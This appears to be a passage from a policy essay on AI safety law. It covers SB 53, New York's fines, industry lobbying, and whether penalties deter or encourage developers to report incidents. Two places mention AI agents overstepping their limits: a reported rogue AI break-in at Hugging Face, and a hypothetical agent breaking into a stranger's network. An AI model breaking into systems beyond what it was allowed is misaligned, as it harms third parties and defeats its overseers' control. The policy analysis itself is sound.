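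Somebody also has to check whether the company kept its promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. It says California still needs better independent testing and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Court cases can also reveal broken promises, but a 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that settlements in which a company neither admits nor denies the allegations produce too little information. If California settled its lawsuit against OpenAI on such terms, customers might never learn whether the company's models were safe to let into their own systems.

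### Rules that miss their target

Companies with billions at stake will try to weaken any of these rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost liability and safety provisions after the technology industry lobbied. New York had planned to fine companies up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but it cut both maximums by 90 percent. Governor Kathy Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection could justify clearer duties, but it doesn't explain the smaller fines.

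Governments also depend on a small group of experts who move between government and the companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California emergency agency that receives incident reports. These moves make it harder for a government to get advice from people with no connection to the industry, though they don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

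Even rules written in good faith can leave gaps. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. This may be because the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Lawmakers can close a gap like this after a break-in, but waiting until after an epidemic may be too late.

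The same is true of fines and damages, which influence a developer only if it takes the threat seriously beforehand. For the worst risks, the law needs to act before the harm occurs. The European Commission can already order changes to a model, and the Senate draft would create a power to block one. Such powers can protect people from a harm that no company could pay for. But the regulator has to judge a risk before anyone has seen the result, and if it is too cautious, it may delay a useful model for months. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

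### Will heavier penalties keep firms quiet?

A firm that faces a $16 million penalty for dumping waste may prefer not to look for leaks, and will be reluctant to report any it finds. Many American states have responded by letting companies keep their environmental audits out of court. Another solution is to lower the penalty for firms that report themselves.

The juice maker that dumped its waste has an even chance of paying $16 million, an expected loss of $8 million. If the law charged firms that came forward only $7 million, the juice maker would do better to confess. The discount would not make dumping worthwhile, because $7 million is still more than the $6 million the company saved.

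The same offer would not work for sugar water. A firm that stays quiet has an even chance of losing $16 million (a $6 million legal penalty and a premium worth $10 million), which is an expected loss of $8 million. A firm that confesses publicly loses the $10 million premium for certain, even if the court charges nothing. The law can more easily reward firms for admitting harm to outsiders than for admitting they cheated customers, because it controls the whole penalty for harming outsiders.

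Some AI incidents harm strangers but may also worry the developer's own customers. If a developer's agent breaks into a stranger's network, the developer may fear that its customers will worry about their own networks, so a lower fine for reporting the incident may not persuade it to do so. Confidential reports to a regulator would remove that fear, but they would also keep customers from learning about a danger they could have avoided by switching.
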